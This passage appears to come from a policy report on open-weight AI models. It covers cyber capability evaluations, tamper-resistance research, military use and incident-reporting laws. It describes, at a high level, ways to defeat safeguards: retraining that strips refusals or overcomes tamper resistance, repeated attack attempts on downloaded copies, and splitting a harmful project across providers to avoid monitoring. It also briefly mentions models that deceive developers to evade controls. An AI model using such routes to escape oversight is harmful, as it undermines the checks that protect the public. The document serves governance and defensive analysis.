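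K3's weights were public for most of that time, so in principle another organisation could have made a similar improvement without telling anyone. But few could have done so, because the gains came from substantially more computing power for training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. A government or a large company could afford that, but a lone criminal would probably have to wait for someone else to make the improvement.

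Moonshot traced the hacking ability to security-related material in its general training data and to security tasks in the later training, and removed both before the release. A version trained without these cuts failed 9.5% of the tasks, so the cuts roughly doubled the failure rate, to 19%. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, says the comparison is rare and worth having, but shows a more modest effect than Moonshot's framing suggests. Somebody who downloads the model could also train it on security material again, which might restore some of the lost ability.

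Smaller amounts of extra training can also improve a model. The French company Mistral released a preview of Large 4 on 6 October and the weights on 29 October. Three weeks of extra training between those dates raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Moonshot ran most of its tests inside Anthropic's Claude Code, so the scores measure the model and good tools together, which makes their effects harder to separate. Anyone who runs the model can attach similar tools.

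### How far open models trail

The gap between open and hosted models depends heavily on the task. When it released Ergo, Amazon (2026) published a comparison based on its own test runs and public leaderboards. The scores below are percentages or points out of 100.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mistral Large 4 | Claude Fable 5.2 (hosted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, coding | 74.2 | 77.9 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
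| Terminal-Bench 4.0, coding | 46.2 | 63.3 | 30.1 | 65.2 |
| FrontierSWE v2, coding | 31.5 | 29.3 | 15.8 | 69.9 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 3.1 | 70.2 |
| Ultra Long Horizon, Amazon's own test | 20.5 | 13.1 | 7.5 | 72.6 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro performs as well as the hosted model on the first two tests and much worse on the rest. Amazon chose the tests and was comparing its own product with its rivals', but it also published the tests on which Ergo did badly.

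Overall scores change with each release. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the firm's Intelligence Index, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026).

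AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had about the same cyber ability as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. AISI concluded, in a passage quoted by Import AI (2026), that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's leading cyber abilities become available without the same safeguards. It also cautioned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps.

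In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights. The model scored 32.2% on a test of writing exploits, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did not do so in any.

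The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. With ordinary access, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol complied with hardly any of the company's advanced cyber requests. For someone without approval, a weaker model that will help may be more useful than a stronger one that refuses, so a capability gap measured in months overstates the protection it gives.

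TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 also completed a simulated attack on a deliberately vulnerable network in one of ten attempts, after the evaluators had given it initial access. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, but if it is 10% and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 22 attempts is about 90% (1 − 0.9²²). Someone running a downloaded copy can keep trying, whereas the user of a hosted model might lose their account during the early failures.

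### Downloads, licences and cloud hosts

Hugging Face can count downloads and may know which accounts made them, but it can't follow a copy that passes from one person to another. Meta tried to control who could download its early Llama model by approving each applicant, but Henderson and colleagues note that the weights soon leaked onto BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

Licences set limits that a developer can enforce only if it learns of a breach. The licence for Amazon's Ergo lets people run, fine-tune, modify and redistribute the model if they follow Amazon's acceptable-use policy, according to Paul's *Amazon launches Ergo, a cost-effective open-weights AI model* (2026). Henderson and colleagues note that a developer may be unable to identify a user who breaks such terms, may lack the money to sue, or may find that the user's country doesn't enforce the licence. Terms work better on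 companies that operate openly. Mistral's Large 4 is free to use unless the user sells model hosting, according to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). Companies that sell hosting presumably need an agreement with Mistral, which would at least tell Mistral who they are.

Those hosts matter because the biggest models don't fit on a home computer. The memory needed just to hold a model is:

Memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

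Large 4 has about a trillion parameters. Compressed to four bits each, they take up about 500 gigabytes, many times the memory of a typical laptop. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, would need about 1,400 gigabytes. Many users will therefore use a cloud company to run these models. eWeek's *Amazon Bedrock Adds 18 Open-Weight Models* describes a catalogue of nearly 100 models on Amazon's service, including some from Mistral and Moonshot.

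How much a cloud company sees depends on what it sells. On a service like Bedrock, it runs the model and processes every request. If it only rents out a server, it may know little beyond the customer's name and the hours of use. An army or a large company can buy its own servers and do without a cloud company. Smaller models can run on a laptop, and people were running versions of Llama on MacBooks by 2023.

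Users also publish modified models, which outsiders can download and test. Henderson and colleagues describe someone who fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on posts from 4chan, a forum full of hate speech, and set it to post there. That case is public because its creator deployed the model openly. A fraudster would have no reason to upload a fine-tuned model for researchers to examine.

### Military work on open models

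Much of the evidence about military use comes from the users' own publications. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some at institutes under the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had used Meta's Llama 2 to build ChatBIT, a tool for intelligence work and answering military questions. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said the use was unauthorised, but it could not revoke access to a model the researchers had already downloaded.

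ChatBIT became known because its makers had described it in an academic paper that June. The paper is good evidence that they built the tool, but it doesn't establish that soldiers used it.

Later reports concern DeepSeek, a Chinese company that also releases its weights. In October 2025 the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, published Cheung and Lau's study *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. Reuters reviewed research papers, patents and procurement records that autumn and found military tenders that mentioned DeepSeek. Investigators can find such documents only while officials leave them public, so a military that classifies its tenders and forbids its researchers to publish could do the same work with little risk of discovery.

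In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) think the debate pays too much attention to weights. They argue that armed forces already adapt commercial models, whether open or closed, and that attackers can extract information about a closed model by querying it. They say the claim that withholding weights protects national security is unsubstantiated. They would rather remove personal data from training, because military systems can use that data to find and target people.

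The Pentagon's use of Claude supports the first point. The second is a less convincing reason to ignore weights, because an attacker who queries a hosted model has to send requests that the host can see. Anthropic, for example, detected somebody using the output of its strongest models to train another model. A developer can't see the requests people make to a model they have downloaded and run themselves.

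### AI text in government documents

Governments also leave traces when they write with AI. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) collected 3,068 public documents from ten American and Chinese sources. They used Pangram, a commercial detector, to estimate how much of each document AI had written, with documents from 2021, before ChatGPT, as a baseline.

The scores for 2021 were close to zero. By 2026 the detector flagged an average of 7% of each Chinese document and 5% of each American one. Four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing. The share was 13% at China's internet regulator and 10% in *Military Review*, a US Army journal. White House science office releases showed no signal, but the sample included only five from 2026.

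An outsider can repeat this measurement every month without anyone's permission, which is useful because the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the American requirement to list uses of AI. But it measures AI use in office writing, so a press officer who polishes an article with a chatbot will raise the score, while an analyst who uses AI to choose targets won't affect it unless the work reaches a public document. The detector also can't identify the model, so it can't separate open models from hosted ones. Atkinson and O'Bryan add that writers can evade detectors and that there is little independent evidence of Pangram's accuracy in Chinese. Pangram's maker partly funded the study.

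A reasonable suggestion is to use a rise in scores to decide where to look more closely, for example in procurement records or interviews.

### Building resistance into the weights

If nobody can watch a downloaded model, the developer might try to make it hard to retrain for harm. Henderson and colleagues first proposed this in 2022 under the name "self-destructing models". In their setup, an adversary has a set of retraining methods F and picks the one that works best:

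Adversary's result = the highest harmful-task performance of f(θ), for any method f in F

The developer looks for weights θ to release that stay good at permitted tasks but need so much data or computing power to learn a harmful task that an adversary would do better to train a new model from scratch.

During training, their algorithm repeatedly simulates an adversary fine-tuning the model, then adjusts the original weights to make the simulated attack less effective. In a small experiment, the language model could still classify people's professions, but retraining it to identify their gender largely failed. Simpler methods that didn't simulate the retraining made little difference.

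The difficulty is that a real adversary can choose a retraining method that the developer never simulated. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) applied a related approach to much larger models and reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of retraining. Later that year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) found that small changes to the retraining could defeat such protections.

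Leaving out dangerous material from the start has held up better. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such text. But they could still use the information when someone supplied it, so adding a search tool, for instance, could restore much of what the filtering had removed.

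Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. A model that has never read certain facts about a virus can't easily work them out, but writing an exploit draws on general programming skill, which developers want their models to have. Moonshot's cuts fit this explanation because they left general coding tasks in place. Moonshot also made the cuts only after it had trained the underlying model.

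### What openness is worth

Outside researchers can inspect the internals of a downloaded model, retrain it and publish what they find without asking its developer. They can also keep studying a version that a hosting company would have retired. Access to weights also helps safety research, because much of the work on tamper resistance requires it.

Another benefit is privacy, because a hospital that runs Large 4 on its own servers doesn't have to send patient records to an AI company. *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) lists privacy, cost and control as the main reasons organisations adopt open models, but warns that many adopters aren't addressing the risks. If the hospital's own staff misuse the model, only the hospital can find out, and it may keep no logs.

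Open models also protect customers from their suppliers. The newsletter issue *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender* criticises Anthropic for sudden rule changes, including a mandatory 30-day retention period for Claude Fable 5 data. The US government then required an export licence for any foreign national to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. A foreign company that had built its product on either model could lose access overnight. One that had downloaded Kimi K3 could keep using it, because nobody can cut off a downloaded copy, including one held by a criminal.

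These benefits are large for most models, whose misuse would do limited harm. They are harder to weigh for models with abilities like those of K3.1 Pro, which defenders and attackers can both use to look for flaws in old code that nobody else reviews.

### The decision to release

A developer that releases a model's weights has to judge the danger correctly beforehand, because it can't tighten the filters the next day as it could with a hosted model. Testing before release therefore mostly takes the place of monitoring.

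Testers have little time to run those tests before the weights are released. Mistral planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and governments before publishing Large 4's weights, according to Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026). Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights within 11 days of the model's debut, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). That is enough time to measure what a model can do now, but to estimate what a buyer could add, testers would also have to retrain it and connect it to tools. The jump from K3 to K3.1 Pro suggests that their estimate could still be much too low.

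Moonshot says that, as a principle, it doesn't want open weights to extend the frontier of cyber ability, and that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Outsiders can't check that comparison because it rests on an internal test. Also, the public could use those closed models only with their safeguards on.

One developer's caution has limited effect if a rival releases an equally capable model. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the exploit tasks, more than K3.1 Pro did after the cuts. An attacker put off by Moonshot's precautions could download DeepSeek's model instead.

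## Laws that require monitoring after release

Moonshot chose to cut its model's hacking skills before release, but DeepSeek was free to do otherwise. A law can hold both companies to the same minimum, at least where they do business. But AI laws tend to regulate how developers train a model more than how people use it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the European Union's AI Act, a revoked American executive order and Britain's emerging code all set their thresholds by the computing used in training, and that none attaches a duty to the computing used to run the model. This is a problem for latent capabilities, because a customer can get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in one design might take only 10²⁴ in another that uses more computing when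 it runs.

Some laws impose duties on developers after release, mostly to report serious incidents. They are much less specific about how hard developers must look for such incidents.

### The European Union

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Since 2 August 2025 the developer of such a model has had to track serious incidents, document them and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI. A serious incident is one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

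In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply with the Act in some other way. Signatories agree to gather information about a model's capabilities and effects after release. The code suggests methods such as collecting reports from users, searching malware and public forums for traces of the model, and analysing usage logs in ways that protect privacy. Because these methods are optional, signatories can monitor their customers very differently.

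Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine these developers on 2 August 2026. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a developer that refuses. A recall would work for a hosted model but not for copies people have already downloaded.

Customers who modify a model usually stay outside these rules. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a customer becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵. A customer who fine-tunes that model with 10²² operations uses one two-thousandth of the threshold, and so does not become a provider even if the fine-tuning removes every refusal.

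The Act also has rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, which apply based on a system's purpose rather than computing. Articles 72 and 73 require providers of these systems to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. A customer who turns a general chatbot into a recruitment tool also becomes a provider, however small the change. Basing the rules on purpose is a better way to deal with latent capabilities, but it relies on the customer admitting to the new purpose. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

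### California and New York

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable models, known as frontier models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws, which all deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers then amended it to resemble California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

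| | EU Act and code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report due | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Main recipient | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Customer who modifies a model | Takes on duties above a third of the original computing | Generally exempt unless its own training is on a frontier scale | Much the same as California |

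The state laws cover fewer incidents than the EU's. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state definitions require actual harm such as death, injury or loss of property, although they also cover a model that deceives its developer to evade controls. In California, a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident threatens more than 50 people with death or serious injury, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. If the incident is a cyberattack, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight.

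The espionage campaign that Anthropic found in September 2025 would probably not have qualified as a reportable incident under SB 53. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and people approved each move to a more serious stage. The theft of $6.34 billion from Binance in October 2026 was easily large enough, but people planned it. A developer in California could therefore learn of either and have no duty under the law to tell the state. The European definition might cover more such cases, because stealing personal data can breach fundamental rights.

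In all three places the deadline runs from when the developer learns about the incident, or establishes that it happened. A company that keeps few records and employs few investigators will learn of fewer incidents, so it will have less to report than a careful competitor. Regulators could easily mistake the lack of reports for safety. The rates of unfavourable results in American arms checks have the same problem, because they depend on which buyers officials choose to examine. To correct for this, a regulator would have to inspect the monitoring itself, for example by planting test cases and counting how many the company notices.

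### What practitioners told the standards institute

Such an inspection is hard to write into law without agreement on what good monitoring looks like. Rao and colleagues' March 2026 study for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the best available record of the disagreements. They drafted categories from 23 papers, then held three workshops in April and May 2025 with participants from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. They expanded the reading list to 87 papers by following citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the workshop quotations by theme.

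The result was six kinds of monitoring, which cover whether a system works as intended, whether its service is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure against attack and misuse, whether it complies with the rules, and what its wider effects are. Only some of this monitoring concerns customers who misuse a model, so a company could do a great deal of it without looking for them.

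Several of the gaps bear directly on the reporting laws:

- Participants knew of no agreed standard for monitoring. One said it was often unclear "what exactly to monitor and how".
- The term "AI incident" has no settled definition, and each public database of incidents uses its own criteria. Participants were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.
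- A developer may not know how people use its model unless the company that sells the application monitors use and passes on what it learns.
- Activity logs can contain personal data that a company may not legally share without consent, and its promises to business customers can block sharing too.
- Participants thought that current incident monitoring depended heavily on news coverage.

The last point fits the history of exported weapons and spyware, where journalists and outside researchers exposed many of the best-known cases. NIST's *New Report*, a web summary of the study, adds that logs are scattered across systems and that methods for detecting deceptive behaviour by models have been studied too little.

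The study collects experts' opinions and doesn't measure how often monitoring fails. People who attend a government workshop on monitoring are likely to be those who take it seriously, so practice elsewhere may be worse. The workshops also took place before the EU published its code and California passed its law. The code and the law have since settled a few of the questions, such as where to send a report, but only for the largest developers and the most serious incidents.

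### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three substantial proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

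| Proposal | Condition for release | Who evaluates | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Government approval | Independent verification organisations | Government can also refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government-set safety standards | Government staff inside the companies | Commerce Secretary can block release and issue emergency halting orders |

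Despite its name, the MONITOR Act, like the others, focuses mostly on the decision to release. An approval is based on the model as it is that day, before the customer fine-tunes it or adds tools. The SAFE AI Act proposes basing staff inside a company, where they would be better able to notice a problem after release if the law let them look at customers' activity as well as at new models. Hashim and colleagues describe the staff's job as testing models before the company uses them internally or releases them. The emergency halting orders would be available almost immediately, but most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months.

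The proposals also differ on incidents. The version of the FRONTIER Act published in July included a confidential channel for developers and members of the public to report incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on that version, which Trahan has since revised, objects that it didn't protect employees from being fired for using the channel. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This gives developers a strong reason to monitor agents, but could make them reluctant to record what they find. Ansari cites research on aviation, where safety reporting works better if investigators are independent and people don't expose themselves to liability by reporting.

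Customers' own modifications get little attention. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts toward it fine-tuning and other substantial changes that "the developer applies" to an earlier model. This stops a developer from avoiding the threshold by splitting one large training run into several small ones, but it doesn't do much about a customer who makes a dangerous change with little compute.

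The White House is also acting without a new law. The SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Advocacy groups want Congress to go further. In a September letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation and others argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow" and asked for compulsory, independent audits. The argument is especially persuasive for monitoring, since an outsider can't tell from a company's published policy whether anybody reads the flags.

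### How banks report suspicious customers

Ansari thinks that financial monitoring is the closest existing model for AI in use, because banks also handle huge numbers of small transactions for customers they don't fully know. The international rules come from the Financial Action Task Force, a body that governments set up to fight money laundering. They work like this:

1. The bank checks who the customer is and what business it does.
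2. It watches transactions for amounts or patterns that don't fit.
3. It sends a suspicious-activity report to a government financial intelligence unit.
4. The unit compares reports from different banks, and can exchange information with units in other countries.

AI companies already do versions of the first two steps. The other two would be new as a general duty, and they address a weakness in the current system, which is that a customer banned by one AI company can move to another. A central unit that received reports from both companies could connect the reports.

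How well monitoring works against a customer who hides their purpose depends on how closely the cover story fits their activity. A supposed translation business that starts scanning networks would stand out, as would a small bakery that began receiving millions from abroad. A fake security firm is harder to catch because its requests match its stated business. Money launderers use the same kind of cover when they mix criminal cash with the takings of a busy restaurant.

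A customer can also divide a harmful project among four providers so that each part looks ordinary. The central unit could put the parts together only if the providers reported them, and no provider would have a reason to. When a bank handles a payment, a second bank usually has its own record of it, but a chatbot's answer goes to the customer's own computer, and nobody besides the provider logs it. An agent's actions on other companies' websites do leave a second record, so this reporting model should suit agents better than chatbots.

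Reporting duties can also produce far too many reports. The classifier in the earlier example raises 95 true flags and about 100,000 false ones. If the law punished a company for each case it failed to report but not for reporting innocent people, its safest policy would be to send every flag to the government. Lawmakers could require a human review first, or penalise careless reports. Ansari notes that financial regulators adjust their reporting thresholds over time instead of fixing them in legislation, and AI regulators would need to do the same.

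### How regulators learn about harmful drugs

Drug regulators approve a medicine after trials and then keep collecting reports of harm. The United States collects these reports in a database called FAERS, and the EU uses one called EudraVigilance. Stein and colleagues describe how the US Food and Drug Administration links effects across the population to what individual doctors observe, then adds a warning label or, in extreme cases, takes the product off the market.

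Monitoring after release suits capabilities that can be switched on after sale because the regulator studies the product as people use it. Most reports concern minor problems, so the system has to pick out the few severe ones quickly. The regulator runs the database of reports itself, so a problem stays on record even if the manufacturer ignores it.

Hiding the purpose is less useful against such a system, because a report starts with the harm. A hospital whose records criminals have encrypted can report the attack whatever the criminals told their AI provider. But a patient knows which pill she took, while the hospital may not know that an AI model was involved, let alone which one. To find out, investigators would need agent identifiers or providers willing to search their logs. Some victims, such as people under surveillance, may never discover the harm.

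The method also reveals problems only after they cause harm. That is tolerable for fraud, where a regulator can learn from the first hundred cases and prevent the next ten thousand, but it would be unacceptable where a model might help someone make a biological weapon.

The two approaches miss different things, so a government could reasonably use both. Neither would do much about a hostile state. Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI in use, from customer checks to off-switches, and finds that at least 15 rely on technology that companies already sell. Ansari rates none of them as adequate against a state that runs models on its own computers. Account limits and separate filters can still work after a customer fine-tunes a model, as long as the model stays on somebody else's platform. The ratings are Ansari's own judgment. A second person rated seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five.

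### Privacy, cost and state surveillance

People tell AI models about their illnesses, marriages and legal problems. Ansari observes that a law requiring companies to monitor each query would be closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and that it is unsettled how much of this existing privacy law allows. Defenders of monitoring can reply that most of it doesn't require a person to read conversations, because software can score a conversation and discard it, and a regulator often needs only totals. Britain's statistics office already receives aggregated data from payment companies, an arrangement that Stein and colleagues suggest as a model for AI. Totals can help spot a trend, but somebody eventually has to read the text to identify a dishonest customer, and the law should specify who may do so and on what grounds.

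Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies because they already record usage for billing and screen it for abuse. Much of their extra expense would be for staff and outside auditors. Cost is a more serious problem for a small firm that builds an app on somebody else's model. Lawmakers can exempt such firms, as California does from some duties for firms below a revenue threshold, but criminals may then choose to buy from them. Who pays the auditors also matters, and the "friendly" auditor alleged in the Super Micro case shows how badly the arrangement could go wrong. Companies also worry that usage figures would reveal promising markets to their competitors. Regulators can keep the figures confidential, though Stein and colleagues note that full confidentiality has led to conflicts between commercial interests and public safety in other industries.

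The objection about state surveillance is the hardest to answer. A government that can demand reports on suspicious users can decide that its critics are suspicious. The Polish agency that used Pegasus against an opposition politician had legal powers and an official reason, and a database of citizens' conversations with AI models would have been even more revealing than his messages. The usual reply is that current laws require companies to report serious incidents, not to hand over conversations in bulk. This is true of the European and Californian rules, and it is a good reason to keep them narrow. A suspicious-activity system modelled on banking would go much further. It would need a rule that officials get a court's permission before seeing the text behind a report, a body outside the police to check how they use it, and a deadline for deleting reports that lead nowhere.

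Secure hardware may eventually ease the conflict by letting a regulator confirm which model answered a query without seeing the query. The regulator could then detect a provider that had secretly swapped in an altered version. The major companies don't yet offer this for ordinary requests to their models, and it wouldn't show what the customer wanted.

Cross-border use complicates these laws. Ansari describes a person in one country who sends a query to a company based in a second. The company answers it in a data centre in a third country, using chips made by a firm from a fourth. Each government could claim a right to inspect the exchange, including governments that the user has good reason to fear. Yet many countries have no frontier developers or large data centres, so they can effectively enforce only rules on use.
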